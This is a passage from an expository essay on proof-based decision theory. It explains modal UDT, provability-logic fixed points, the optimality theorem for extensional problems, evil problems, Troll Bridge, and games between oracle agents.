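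Take an agent with a halting oracle in a world that pays $10 for action 1 and $5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to $10, and takes action 2 otherwise. Let A stand for "A()=1" and U for "U()=10". PA can prove two equivalences by inspecting the two programs:

U ↔ A
A ↔ □(A → U)

Slepnev's example with the chocolate had the same two lines. The agent's line mentions U only inside the □, while the world's line mentions A outside any □. This matches the programs, since the world can run the agent and use its answer. If the agent also ran the world, neither would finish, so the agent has to reason about the world's code instead. Fallenstein based two definitions on this difference in a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, in which every letter is inside a □. A decision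 problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, which may mention the agent's actions inside or outside a □.

Substituting the first line into the second gives A ↔ □(A → A), an equation with A on both sides. Such an equation may have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or many, like p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. But if every p on the right-hand side is inside a □, the fixed-point theorem of GL guarantees a solution that doesn't contain p. The solution is also unique, in the sense that GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Barasz and colleagues carry this uniqueness over to arithmetic: if PA proves that two sentences satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves that they are equivalent. So we can find out what a complicated program with an oracle does by finding any formula that solves its equation.

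The solution to A ↔ □(A → A) is ⊤, because PA proves ⊤ → ⊤ and also proves that it does. So PA proves A ↔ ⊤, that is, that the agent takes action 1. PA could never prove this about the 2011 agent or Nisan's formula, because both would respond to such a proof by playing chicken.

Slepnev solves the agent's equation, A ↔ □(A → U), for four different worlds:

| World | Solution for A | Is U true? |
|---|---|---|
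| U is always true | ⊤ | yes |
| U is always false | □⊥ | no |
| U ↔ A | ⊤ | yes |
| U ↔ ¬A | □⊥ | yes, if PA is consistent |

The last row is the reversed chocolate offer. Since A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, the equation becomes A ↔ □¬A. □⊥ is a solution, because substituting it for A turns the right-hand side into the statement that PA proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem is equivalent to □⊥.

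So A makes U true whenever that is possible. Slepnev calls this "logical causality", meaning a kind of influence that makes sense among facts of arithmetic, where there is no physical causation. Demski objected that the name is too broad, because it suggests an answer to questions such as "What if π were 3?", while the model deals only with suppositions about the agent's own actions.

### Searching from the best outcome down

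With more than two actions, let A₁, A₂, … say that the agent takes action 1, action 2 and so on, and let U₁, U₂, … say which outcome occurs, numbered from best to worst. (The subscripts no longer refer to Nisan's two players.) GL must prove that exactly one of the A's is true and exactly one of the U's. Modal UDT is the list of formulas that describes this procedure:

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
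    for each action i, in order:
        if PA proves "A_i → U_j":
            take action i
take action 1                     # default
```

The formula A₂ is true exactly when PA proves A₂ → Uⱼ for some j and doesn't prove any implication that comes earlier in the search. The default adds one more case to the formula for A₁. Slepnev's original version first collects all the provable implications, then picks one with the best outcome. This leads to the same choice if it breaks ties the same way.

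Fallenstein gave a general recipe for turning a program of this kind into formulas. With two actions and two outcomes, PA might prove any of four implications, so there are sixteen possible sets of proved implications. For each set, one writes a formula expressing that PA proves exactly those implications, then works out which action the program would take. The formula for an action joins with "or" the formulas for all the sets that lead to it.

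Modal UDT has no chicken rule, so PA may prove that the agent won't take some action, and it then proves that this action leads to every outcome. In a fair problem where PA proves the true outcome of every action, these spurious implications do no harm:

1. Let j be the best outcome that any action leads to. PA proves an implication from some action to j, so the search stops there or earlier.
2. Wherever it stops, the agent takes the action in that implication. The "if" part is then true, and since PA is sound, so is the "then" part. The agent gets the outcome that the implication promised.
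3. The search goes from best to worst, so that outcome is at least as good as j. No action leads to anything better than j, so the agent gets j.

The spurious implications that misled the earlier agents promised too little, and here those come too late in the search to matter.

The same argument works when an action consists of several separate choices. In one of Slepnev's examples, the agent sets two sentences to true or false and succeeds only if the first is true and the second false. PA proves that this combination succeeds. A proof that another combination succeeds can't lead the agent to pick it, because the agent would then fail.

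Slepnev remarked in the comments that the chicken rule was gone and that he no longer remembered why they had needed it. Fallenstein and Demski pointed out that the agent still plays chicken implicitly, because it searches from the best outcome down, as Benson-Tilsen's agent did when it tried the highest utilities first. Demski thought an explicit rule might still be useful to an agent that works with probabilities, because the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an action divides by zero if the action has probability zero.

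### Calculating what the agent does

Modal UDT needs an oracle to run, but an ordinary computer can work out what it does in any problem written in GL. The method assigns truth values at ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within each rank, and there is one rule for □:

- □P is true at rank n if P is true at every rank below n.

There are no ranks below 0, so every □ is true at rank 0, even □⊥. The values of a few formulas show the pattern:

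| Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

The first and last rows agree at every rank, which confirms the solution to A ↔ □¬A.

Ranks 0 and 1 correspond to the first two rows of Nisan's table of cases. At rank 0, PA is inconsistent. At rank 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. The higher ranks subdivide Nisan's third case. PA proves a formula without propositional letters exactly when the formula is true at every rank.

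A formula's true value is the one it keeps as the ranks go up. Once □A is false, it stays false, because the rank where A was false is below all later ones. So each boxed formula changes its value at most once, and a formula with boxes nested d deep has settled by rank d. At every rank below d, the sentence □…□⊥, with d boxes, is true. If PA is sound, that sentence is false of the actual natural numbers, so those ranks don't describe them and we can disregard those ranks.

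The method handles self-referential equations just as easily. In A ↔ □(A → U), the value of A at rank n depends only on lower ranks, so we can fill in A at rank 0, then U at rank 0, then A at rank 1, and so on. Earlier values determine each new one, which informally explains why there is exactly one solution.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent lists the five before the ten. At rank 0, every □ is true, so the agent acts on the first implication it checks, "if I take the five, I get $10". It takes the five and gets $5. At rank 1, that implication is no longer provable, because it is false at rank 0. The next one, "if I take the ten, I get $10", is true at rank 0, so the agent takes the ten. It also takes the ten at every later rank, so it really takes the ten. But PA doesn't prove this, because the agent takes the five at rank 0.

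If the ten comes first instead, the agent takes the ten at every rank, so PA proves that it does. PA therefore proves the spurious implication "if I take the five, I get $10", but the agent has already stopped searching. This was Fallenstein's example against Slepnev's first statement of the result, which said that spurious implications would be unprovable. Slepnev accepted the correction that either the agent gets the best possible outcome or there are no spurious implications for it to find.

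Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff used this kind of calculation in a program that works out how pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended it to modal UDT. On one problem, the program's output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, so they rechecked the proof and found a mistake.

No such program could exist for Nisan's agent, because payoffs in Nisan's worlds can depend on whether an arbitrary program halts. GL can describe only worlds that depend on what the agent does and on what PA proves about a few sentences, and this restriction makes the agent's behaviour computable.

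### Fair problems that PA cannot analyse

The result about spurious implications assumed that the problem was fair and that PA could prove the outcome of every action. GL lets us state the first assumption exactly. A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. If A and B are the lists of action sentences for two agents, and P(A) and P(B) are the outcomes they get, then the problem is provably extensional when GL proves:

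(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B))

GL always proves this condition if the agent's action appears in the problem only outside any □. If the action appears inside a □, the condition may fail even when the agents do the same thing. For example, let one agent be the sentence ⊤ and the other ¬□⊥. Both sentences are true, but PA proves only the first, so a world that rewards agents whose action is provable would reward only the first agent.

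In an extensional problem, every action has one true outcome, but PA may be unable to prove which. Suppose action 1 earns a reward if PA is consistent, action 2 earns it if PA is inconsistent, and the other action earns a punishment in each case. This problem is extensional because it doesn't mention the agent's action inside a □. The right choice is action 1, since PA is consistent.

We might expect PA-based modal UDT to find no implications at all here, since PA can't tell which action earns the reward. The agent would then take its default, action 1, and be lucky. The ranks show that something else happens:

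| Rank | Action that earns the reward | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | punishment |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | punishment |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | reward |
| 3 and above | 1 | 2 | punishment |

At rank 0, the agent acts on the first implication, "action 1 leads to the reward", and is wrong. At rank 1, it acts on the second, "action 2 leads to the reward", and is wrong again. At rank 2, both have failed, so it acts on "action 1 leads to the punishment" and earns the reward, which refutes that implication too. From rank 3 on, only "action 2 leads to the punishment" is left. This implication is true at every rank, so PA proves it, and the agent takes action 2 because that is the only action whose outcome it can prove.

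If the agent listed action 2 first, the same calculation would give actions 2, 2, 1, 1, … at successive ranks, and the agent would get the reward. So when PA can't prove what the actions lead to, the result can depend on the order in which the agent lists them, as it did for Benson-Tilsen's agent.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent assume that PA is consistent. GL can express proofs in a stronger system without a new symbol, because PA with an extra axiom φ proves P exactly when PA alone proves φ → P. So we replace each □P in the agent's formulas with □(φ → P). The agent then ignores every rank where φ is false.

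With φ = ¬□⊥, the agent ignores rank 0. Action 1 earns the reward at every other rank, so the agent proves this and takes action 1.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that the same remedy works for every provably extensional problem. For each one, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get. The theorem grew out of a similar result about proofs of limited length, which Fallenstein found with Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran.

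For each action, consider the constant agent that takes it in every problem. The simplest choice of φ lists the outcome that each of these agents actually gets. Let j be the best outcome on the list, and let i be the first action that leads to it.

1. PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ. If modal UDT takes action i, it does the same as the constant agent for i. By extensionality it gets the same outcome, and φ says that this outcome is j.
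2. The search therefore stops at this implication or earlier.
3. The agent takes the action in the implication where it stops. PA+φ is sound, because φ is true, so the agent gets the outcome that the implication promises.
4. That outcome is at least as good as j. By extensionality, no agent can do better than the best constant agent, so modal UDT gets j.

This is the earlier argument about spurious implications, with PA+φ in place of PA. By itself, it's not very impressive, because if a programmer has to list what every action leads to, the agent has little left to work out.

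Fallenstein and Herreshoff found that the list is unnecessary. Each statement on it is a modal formula without letters, so its truth value stops changing after some rank. Since the statements are all true, they all hold from some rank d on. The axiom ¬□…□⊥, with d boxes, excludes the ranks below d, and so is enough to prove the whole list. The agent therefore needs only a strong enough assumption of consistency, and no information about the particular problem.

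These assumptions form a sequence. In the notation of Barasz and colleagues, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the consistency of PA+2, and so on. PA+n amounts to PA with the axiom ¬□…□⊥, where □ appears n times. All these systems are sound if PA is. For each provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal with PA+n for every large enough n. Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

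Paul Christiano suggested a stronger theorem that compares modal UDT with a particular rival. In a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if its system is sound and proves both which action the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets.

To prove this, let the rival take action i and get outcome j. By extensionality, the agent's system proves that modal UDT would also get j if it took i. So the search stops at Aᵢ → Uⱼ or at another implication whose outcome is at least as good. Because the system is sound, the agent gets the outcome in the implication where the search stops.

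The agent only has to be able to work out what the rival does and the resulting outcome. It doesn't have to know the outcomes of the other actions, or even which action is best. The original theorem is the special case where the rival is the best constant agent.

### Evil problems

The theorem lets the choice of system depend on the problem. A single agent that is optimal in every extensional problem would be better, but no such agent exists. For any decision theory, there is a fair problem in which that theory does badly and a very simple agent does well. A LessWrong user, drnickbone, made this argument informally, and Fallenstein later stated it in GL.

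The "evil" problem for a given decision theory, which we can call the target, computes what the target would do in that same problem and compares this with what the actual agent does. The agent gets a reward if the two actions differ and a punishment if they are the same.

Let B₁ and B₂ say which of two actions the target takes. The problem consists of two formulas:

U₁ ↔ ¬(A ↔ B)      (reward)
U₂ ↔ (A ↔ B)       (punishment)

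The fixed-point theorem provides formulas for B that contain no letters, so the problem is fully specified. The actual agent's action, A, appears in the problem only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. The target also appears in it, but every agent faces the same comparison, and only the agent's action affects the result.

Suppose the target is modal UDT with PA. When the target itself faces the problem, A and B are the same, so PA proves that it gets the punishment whatever it does. "Action 1 leads to the reward" then reduces to "the target doesn't take action 1", and likewise for action 2. The search checks four things in order:

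1. Does PA prove that the target won't take action 1? If so, take action 1.
2. Does PA prove that the target won't take action 2? If so, take action 2.
3. Does PA prove that action 1 leads to the punishment? If so, take action 1.
4. Does PA prove that action 2 leads to the punishment? If so, take action 2.

At rank 0, the first check succeeds automatically, so the target takes action 1. At rank 1, the first check fails because the target took action 1 at rank 0, but the second succeeds, so the target takes action 2. At rank 2, the first two checks fail and the third succeeds because the punishment is certain, so the target takes action 1, as it does at every later rank. The target therefore really takes action 1 and gets the punishment. The agent that always takes action 2 gets the reward.

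Now put a stronger version of modal UDT into the same problem. It uses PA+2, whose extra axiom is ¬□□⊥, so it ignores ranks 0 and 1:

| Rank | Target (PA) | Stronger agent (PA+2) | Stronger agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | punishment |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | reward |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | punishment |
| 3 and above | 1 | 2 | reward |

At ranks 0, 1 and 2, the stronger agent has no lower rank to take into account, so it acts on the first implication, "action 1 leads to the reward". That implication is false at rank 2, where the target also takes action 1. At rank 3, the agent therefore moves on to "action 2 leads to the reward". From then on, it takes action 2 and gets the reward, as the theorem requires.

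Christiano's theorem helps explain the difference. The rival to match always takes action 2. PA proves what this rival does, but not that it gets the reward, because at rank 1 the target also takes action 2. PA+2 excludes rank 1, so it proves both. PA+1 would also have worked here, although it can't prove what the rival gets, since the theorem's condition is sufficient for doing well but not necessary.

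The PA+2 agent is the target of another evil problem, where it takes actions 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, … and gets the punishment, while the constant agent that takes action 2 again gets the reward. The PA-based agent also fails here, even though it isn't the target. It takes actions 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, …, because PA can't exclude rank 3, where taking action 2 leads to the punishment. A still stronger system handles this problem but has its own evil problem. So for each extensional problem, some PA+n is strong enough, but no single PA+n is strong enough for all of them.

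A commenter on Fallenstein's formal version thought this was less damaging than it looks. The commenter had in mind agents with limited time to think, where the winner has to think for longer than the target. On this view, the evil problem contains a calculation slightly too long for the target to finish, and the winner has more information without being any wiser. The target's decision theory could do just as well if someone told it what the winner does. The ranks partly support this, since the PA+2 agent follows the same procedure as the PA-based one and differs only in its axiom. But the constant agent does no calculation. It wins because the reward happens to be on action 2, and it would lose if the target really took action 2.

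Fallenstein later pointed out that the optimality theorem compares the agent with other agents that could replace it, and by that standard the target does badly in its own evil problem. We could instead consider what would have happened if the target itself had acted differently. The prediction would then have matched the different action, and the target would still have received the punishment.

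## Does the agent picture the consequences of its options correctly?

To judge whether an agent would have done better by acting differently, we need to know what the actions it didn't take would have led to. In 2015, Fallenstein turned modal UDT's use of proofs into a general method for working this out, and then found a problem where the method gives a definite answer that looks wrong.

Fallenstein described the method in *Third-person counterfactuals*. The name refers to asking whether somebody else should have acted differently, whereas an agent uses first-person counterfactuals to make its own choice. On Fallenstein's definition, action i leads to outcome j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. The second condition excludes spurious implications. There are three possible results:

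- PA proves ¬Aᵢ, and the method gives no answer.
- PA does not prove ¬Aᵢ and proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ for one outcome j, which is the answer.
- PA proves neither ¬Aᵢ nor any such implication, so the consequences of action i are ambiguous.

If an agent's code is just "take action 3", the method gives no answer about actions 1 and 2. Fallenstein thought this was reasonable. The agent's formulas are then just ⊥, ⊥ and ⊤, and there is no way to tell which occurrences of ⊤ and ⊥ in the world's formulas are supposed to represent this agent.

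Fallenstein calls an agent and its world "fully informative" if the method gives an answer for every action. In that case, modal UDT always takes the action with the best answer, because it searches from the best outcome down. Whether this is a good choice depends on whether the answers are right.

### Models with false proofs

A model of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, and others contain all the ordinary numbers followed by extra, "nonstandard" ones. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model, so an agent that asks whether PA proves A()=a ⇒ U()=u is in effect asking whether U()=u in every model where A()=a. These models include the ordinary numbers if a is the action the agent takes, and are all nonstandard otherwise.

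The same agent can act differently in different models because its action depends on which proofs exist, and proofs are coded by numbers. In a nonstandard model, an extra number may satisfy the formula for "codes a proof that A()≠2" even though it codes no real proof. The chicken rule then makes the agent take action 2 in that model. When PA proves the true result of every action, the agent takes an action it really rejects only in models of this kind.

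The agent therefore judges the actions it rejects by what happens in strange worlds, where a proof rules out the action and the agent takes it because of that proof. Modal UDT's search has a similar effect. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends only on what the agent does, but it can mislead the agent if the payoff also depends on what PA proves.

### A definite answer that looks wrong

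Fallenstein's problem has two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 yields the middle outcome. Action 1 yields the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields the worst. With ∧ for "and", the formulas are:

U₁ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁      (best)
U₂ ↔ A₂                      (middle)
U₃ ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁        (worst)

If PA is sound, no agent gets the worst outcome, because it would have to take action 1 even though PA proves that it doesn't. Action 1 is therefore the better choice. For an agent that simply takes action 1, □¬A₁ becomes □⊥, which is false, so the agent gets the best outcome.

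The ranks show what modal UDT does if it lists action 1 first:

| Rank | Implication the agent acts on | Action | Outcome | Outcome for an agent that always takes action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 leads to the best outcome | 1 | worst | worst |
| 1 | action 2 leads to the best outcome | 2 | middle | best |
| 2 and above | action 2 leads to the middle outcome | 2 | middle | best |

At rank 0, where every □ is true, the agent acts on the first implication it checks and gets the worst outcome. From rank 1 on, it takes action 2, which is its actual action.

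The implication A₁ → U₃ is true at every rank, because both parts are true at rank 0 and A₁ is false at all later ranks. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. PA doesn't prove ¬A₁, which is false at rank 0, so Fallenstein's test doesn't classify the implication as spurious. The conclusion about action 1 depends entirely on rank 0, where PA is inconsistent.

Listing action 2 first doesn't help. The agent then takes action 1 only at rank 1, where □¬A₁ is true because the agent took action 2 at rank 0. Again, the only rank with action 1 has the worst outcome. An agent that uses PA+1 and lists action 1 first ignores rank 0, takes action 1 at every rank and gets the best outcome. But if the problem also uses provability in PA+1 instead of PA, this agent fails in the same way.

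The optimality theorem doesn't apply because the problem is not provably extensional. If A₁ is ⊤ for one agent and ¬□⊥ for another, both take action 1 at rank 1, but the first gets the best outcome and the second the worst.

Modal UDT had already failed in a problem where the right action depended on whether PA was consistent. In that problem, the consequences of action 1 are ambiguous under Fallenstein's method, which is a warning not to expect the best choice. Here the method gives a definite answer for both actions, so there is no such warning, even though one of the answers looks wrong. Modal UDT chose optimally according to those answers.

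A commenter suggested letting the method use any true axiom φ, so long as PA+φ doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. Fallenstein liked the idea, which helps when PA is too weak to determine an outcome. But it can't fix the method in this example, because any φ that excludes rank 0 also excludes the only rank where the agent takes action 1. PA+φ then proves ¬A₁, so the amended method can't use φ.

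### Two agents that differ only in their chicken rule

Models in which PA is inconsistent had caused a different problem in 2013. Karl, a LessWrong user, compared two versions of Slepnev's agent, both with access to an oracle. Agent A first checks whether PA proves that it won't defect, while agent A′ first checks whether PA proves that it won't cooperate. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karl asked what happens if A plays A′ in a version where a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

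In a model where PA is inconsistent, both first checks succeed, so A defects, A′ cooperates, and A gets 5. Everything PA proves must be true in this model, so PA can't prove any payoff other than 5 for A's defection or other than 0 for A′'s cooperation. A′ therefore never cooperates, since it would need a proof that defecting is no better. If PA proved that A gets 5 by defecting and A acted on that proof, A would be defecting against a player that doesn't cooperate. It wouldn't get 5, and PA would have proved something false. So A lacks a usable proof for at least one action and gives up.

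If PA is sound, none of the chicken checks succeeds, but their order still affects the game. Slepnev replied that the original proof was meant only for identical players. A commenter proposed dropping the checks and using a stronger oracle to find the highest provable lower bound on the payoff, returning an error if there is no highest bound. Karl showed that this agent always returns an error. If PA proved that the agent returned an error, PA would also prove every lower bound for every action, so there would be no highest bound and the agent would return an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent returns an error, so the agent returns one.

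### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a similar difficulty as a story and credits the results to Eisenstat, whose counterexample about proof length was the original version. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In Demski's first version, crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, while staying yields 0. The agent is modal UDT, and we can suppose it checks crossing before staying.

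Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument takes place inside PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Either of these conflicts with X, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA therefore also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the "if" part is false. It can verify that this proof exists, and the agent crosses whenever it does. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
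5. From lines 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves X, then X is true: PA ⊢ □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ X.

PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the agent stays. A commenter noticed that Demski had applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. That step isn't valid in general, because A → (□B → B) does not imply A → B. Lines 6 and 7 avoid the problem by applying the theorem to the whole implication X.

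At each rank, this agent behaves as it did in Fallenstein's problem. It crosses only at rank 0, where it gets −10, and stays at every later rank. But unlike Fallenstein's problem, Troll Bridge is provably extensional, because the troll's test doesn't mention the agent's action. The optimality theorem therefore applies, and an agent that uses PA+1 crosses safely. To stop that agent, the troll would have to test whether PA+1 is consistent.

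A commenter called Stuart objected that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default, and was suspicious of a result that depended so heavily on the agent's code. The order in which the agent checks its actions also matters. If modal UDT checks staying before crossing, it stays at rank 0 and crosses at every later rank, so it gets 10. Demski replied that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on its default action, and that we can change the troll to match the agent. A troll that tests PA+1 stops the agent that checks staying first.

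### Is it a mistake to stay?

Demski objects to the first agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when one would expect it to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski doesn't criticise its decision, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, and so can't establish that the bridge is safe.

Demski compares this with the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Similarly, the agent at the bridge treats crossing as evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

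One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent should stay. Demski accepted this summary but objected to judging an action by what it would reveal about the agent's sanity. A chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by sacrificing a queen would be wrong to reason "only bad players give up their queen, and a bad player would bungle the rest, so I should keep it".

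The commenter answered that a weak player may be right to distrust such a move. Demski conceded that a move that looks unwise can be evidence that the player will play badly later, but not if the expected bad play is the only reason the move looks unwise. It is less clear whether the proof about the bridge is circular in this way. Demski accepted that the agent who acts only on proofs might be closer to the sensible player.

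Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. This agrees with Eisenstat's diagnosis that the proof runs causally backwards.

### An agent that weighs risks

The case against staying is stronger for an agent that uses probabilities. In Demski's second version, the agent takes the action with the higher expected utility, stays if there is a tie, and is certain of everything its logic proves. It also has a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of this rule.

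Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can only have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent stays.

The result doesn't depend on how bad the explosion is. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would pass up the 10, however unlikely it thought its logic was to fail. It is certain of the bad outcome, so it isn't acting out of caution.

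Letting the agent learn from experience may not help. Suppose it sometimes acts at random to explore, and the troll counts random crossing as a dumb reason. Demski argues that an agent might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and never cross again except at random. The example uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market in which programs trade bets.

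*passing troll bridge* also concludes that the agent probably stops crossing if it assigns 100% probability to any statement as soon as it is proved. The post describes a modified market in which a well-funded trader keeps betting on crossing. An agent using this market seems able to cross reliably, although the argument relies on an unproved result about gambling. The post calls this solution "horribly hacky" and predicts that a better one would not need random exploration.

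An agent without logical reasoning can start out believing crossing is good and find that it is. Demski therefore sees Troll Bridge as a problem for agents that reason about themselves, and in particular for the chicken rule. But Benson-Tilsen showed that a class of simple agents needs the rule to avoid spurious proofs, so removing it would bring back the 5-and-10 problem.

### Which facts should change with the action?

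To imagine acting differently, an agent has to change some facts and keep others fixed. In Newcomb's problem, UDT requires the prediction to change with the action. In Troll Bridge, it seems that PA's consistency should stay fixed. Logical implication doesn't distinguish these cases, because PA proves both that the predictor's copy one-boxes if the agent does and that PA is inconsistent if the agent crosses.

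The brain-scan example in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, where the agent pictures its choice beforehand, raises the same question. A commenter suggested imagining one world where the agent pictures and takes the five and another where it pictures and takes the ten. Neither world contains a contradiction, because the picture changes with the choice. The post's author replied that the agent really takes the five and only imagines taking the ten. The commenter thought the picturing was just a mental quirk, but the post's second example replaces it with a perfect predictor. In that case, changing the forecast along with the choice is exactly what UDT recommends. It is hard to find a general rule that allows this without also changing the consistency of PA.

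*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents a close relative of UDT in which an agent imagining a different action should change all and only the things that depend on the output of its decision procedure. The paper offers no satisfactory method for identifying these things, but regards this as a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. People manage with reasonable heuristics, and an agent may need to answer only limited questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. That is encouraging for Newcomb's problem, but in Troll Bridge the agent must also recognise which apparent dependencies to ignore.

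### Is there a fact to get right?

In an extensional problem, there is a fact about what each action leads to. By this standard, modal UDT is wrong about Troll Bridge, since any agent that actually crosses gets 10. It is also wrong about Fallenstein's problem. That problem isn't provably extensional, but if PA is sound, every agent that actually takes action 1 gets the best outcome.

But these facts concern agents that take the action, and the question was what would happen if this agent took it. The two can differ, as in the evil problem. One could defend modal UDT by saying that an agent with its code could cross only if PA were inconsistent. This defence treats the code as fixed and PA's consistency as open, although both are already settled.

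An agent can't directly observe what would have followed from an action it didn't take. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that an agent using logical induction may never correct its beliefs about untaken actions, so we can't guarantee that it learns to take the ten in the 5-and-10 problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives an example from Newcomb's problem in which the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. An agent that one-boxes and gets $10 can go on believing that two-boxing would have yielded $11.

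In response, Eisenstat stopped looking for one correct procedure. As Demski describes this view, rational agents may hold different beliefs about untaken actions, just as they may assign different probabilities, provided that they obey certain rules. One rule is that if the agent takes an action, its belief about the result must match what happens. The agent at the bridge can then expect 10 from crossing even after proving that crossing implies −10. It crosses, so the Löbian argument fails. But this rule alone permits two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

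Demski also concludes that an agent's expectations about its actions should agree with its ordinary conditional expectations in real situations. If they differ, the agent can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money overall. But Demski thinks the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other, so they could still differ inside a hypothetical argument. At the bridge, both expectations for crossing are 10. The Löbian argument starts from the assumption that there is a proof that crossing yields −10. This lowers only the conditional expectation, so the agent still crosses under that assumption and the argument never reaches its conclusion.

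This shows how a solution might work, but Demski had not found rules that would produce such expectations. A commenter objected that the agent needs a way to revise its belief that crossing yields 10 when that belief is wrong, and that its decision at the bridge should depend on how likely it otherwise thinks PA is to be consistent.

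## What happens when other reasoners predict the agent?

In the troll bridge problem, the agent's payoff depended on whether PA is consistent. When another player reasons about the agent, the payoff also depends on what that player can prove about the agent.

In the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev described how far the method extended to two-player games. The game is trivial if both players run the same algorithm and have the same payoffs. Games between players with different algorithms seemed "moderately difficult", and the candidate solutions without an oracle worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance. Slepnev had "no foothold at all" on games with unequal payoffs.

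### An opponent that looks for matching moves

A reader called Douglas proposed a test case in which Slepnev's oracle agent A, with its chicken rule, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent B. B cooperates if S proves A()=B() and defects otherwise. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

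Slepnev first argued that A would give up and B would defect. S never proves that anything is unprovable, so it can't prove that A won't play chicken. Slepnev inferred from this that S can't prove A()=B() either. B would then defect, but S couldn't prove this, so A wouldn't find a payoff for each action.

Douglas saw that the inference was too general, because the same reasoning would show that S can't prove A()=A(). Two players may act alike in every case, including the cases where they play chicken. Douglas had also meant B to have a chicken rule. Slepnev withdrew the argument. He and Douglas then worked out when such players would play chicken, but they didn't settle the game.

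The ranks of provability logic settle both versions. Let S be PA, and suppose A first checks whether PA proves that it won't cooperate, then whether PA proves that it won't defect:

| Rank | B has no chicken rule | B has the same chicken rule as A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| 1 | A defects, B cooperates | both defect |
| 2 | both defect | both cooperate |
| 3 and above | A gives up, B defects | both cooperate |

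In both versions, the chicken rule makes A cooperate at rank 0 and defect at rank 1. If B has no such rule, it still cooperates at rank 1, because both players made the same move at rank 0. Their moves differ at rank 1, so B defects from rank 2 on. At rank 2, A defects because "if I defect, I get 3" holds at the lower ranks, but it gets 1. After that, no single payoff for defecting fits all the lower ranks, so A gives up. Slepnev's first answer was therefore correct for this version, despite the incorrect argument for it.

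If B plays chicken in the same order as A, the players match at every rank. PA then proves A()=B(), and both players cooperate, as exact copies would. But if B checks the two actions in the opposite order, the players differ at rank 0, and A gives up, as in the game Karl described.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

A harder case, from the computer scientist Gary Drescher, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program, but the predictor can't run the agent's and has to reason about it in general terms. Slepnev posted the problem on LessWrong in May 2011, the year after *What a reduction of “could” could look like*.

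The agent runs the predictor and learns what is in the opaque box. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. This reasoning is short enough for the predictor to follow without simulating anything, so the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't work out the prediction might have got $1 million.

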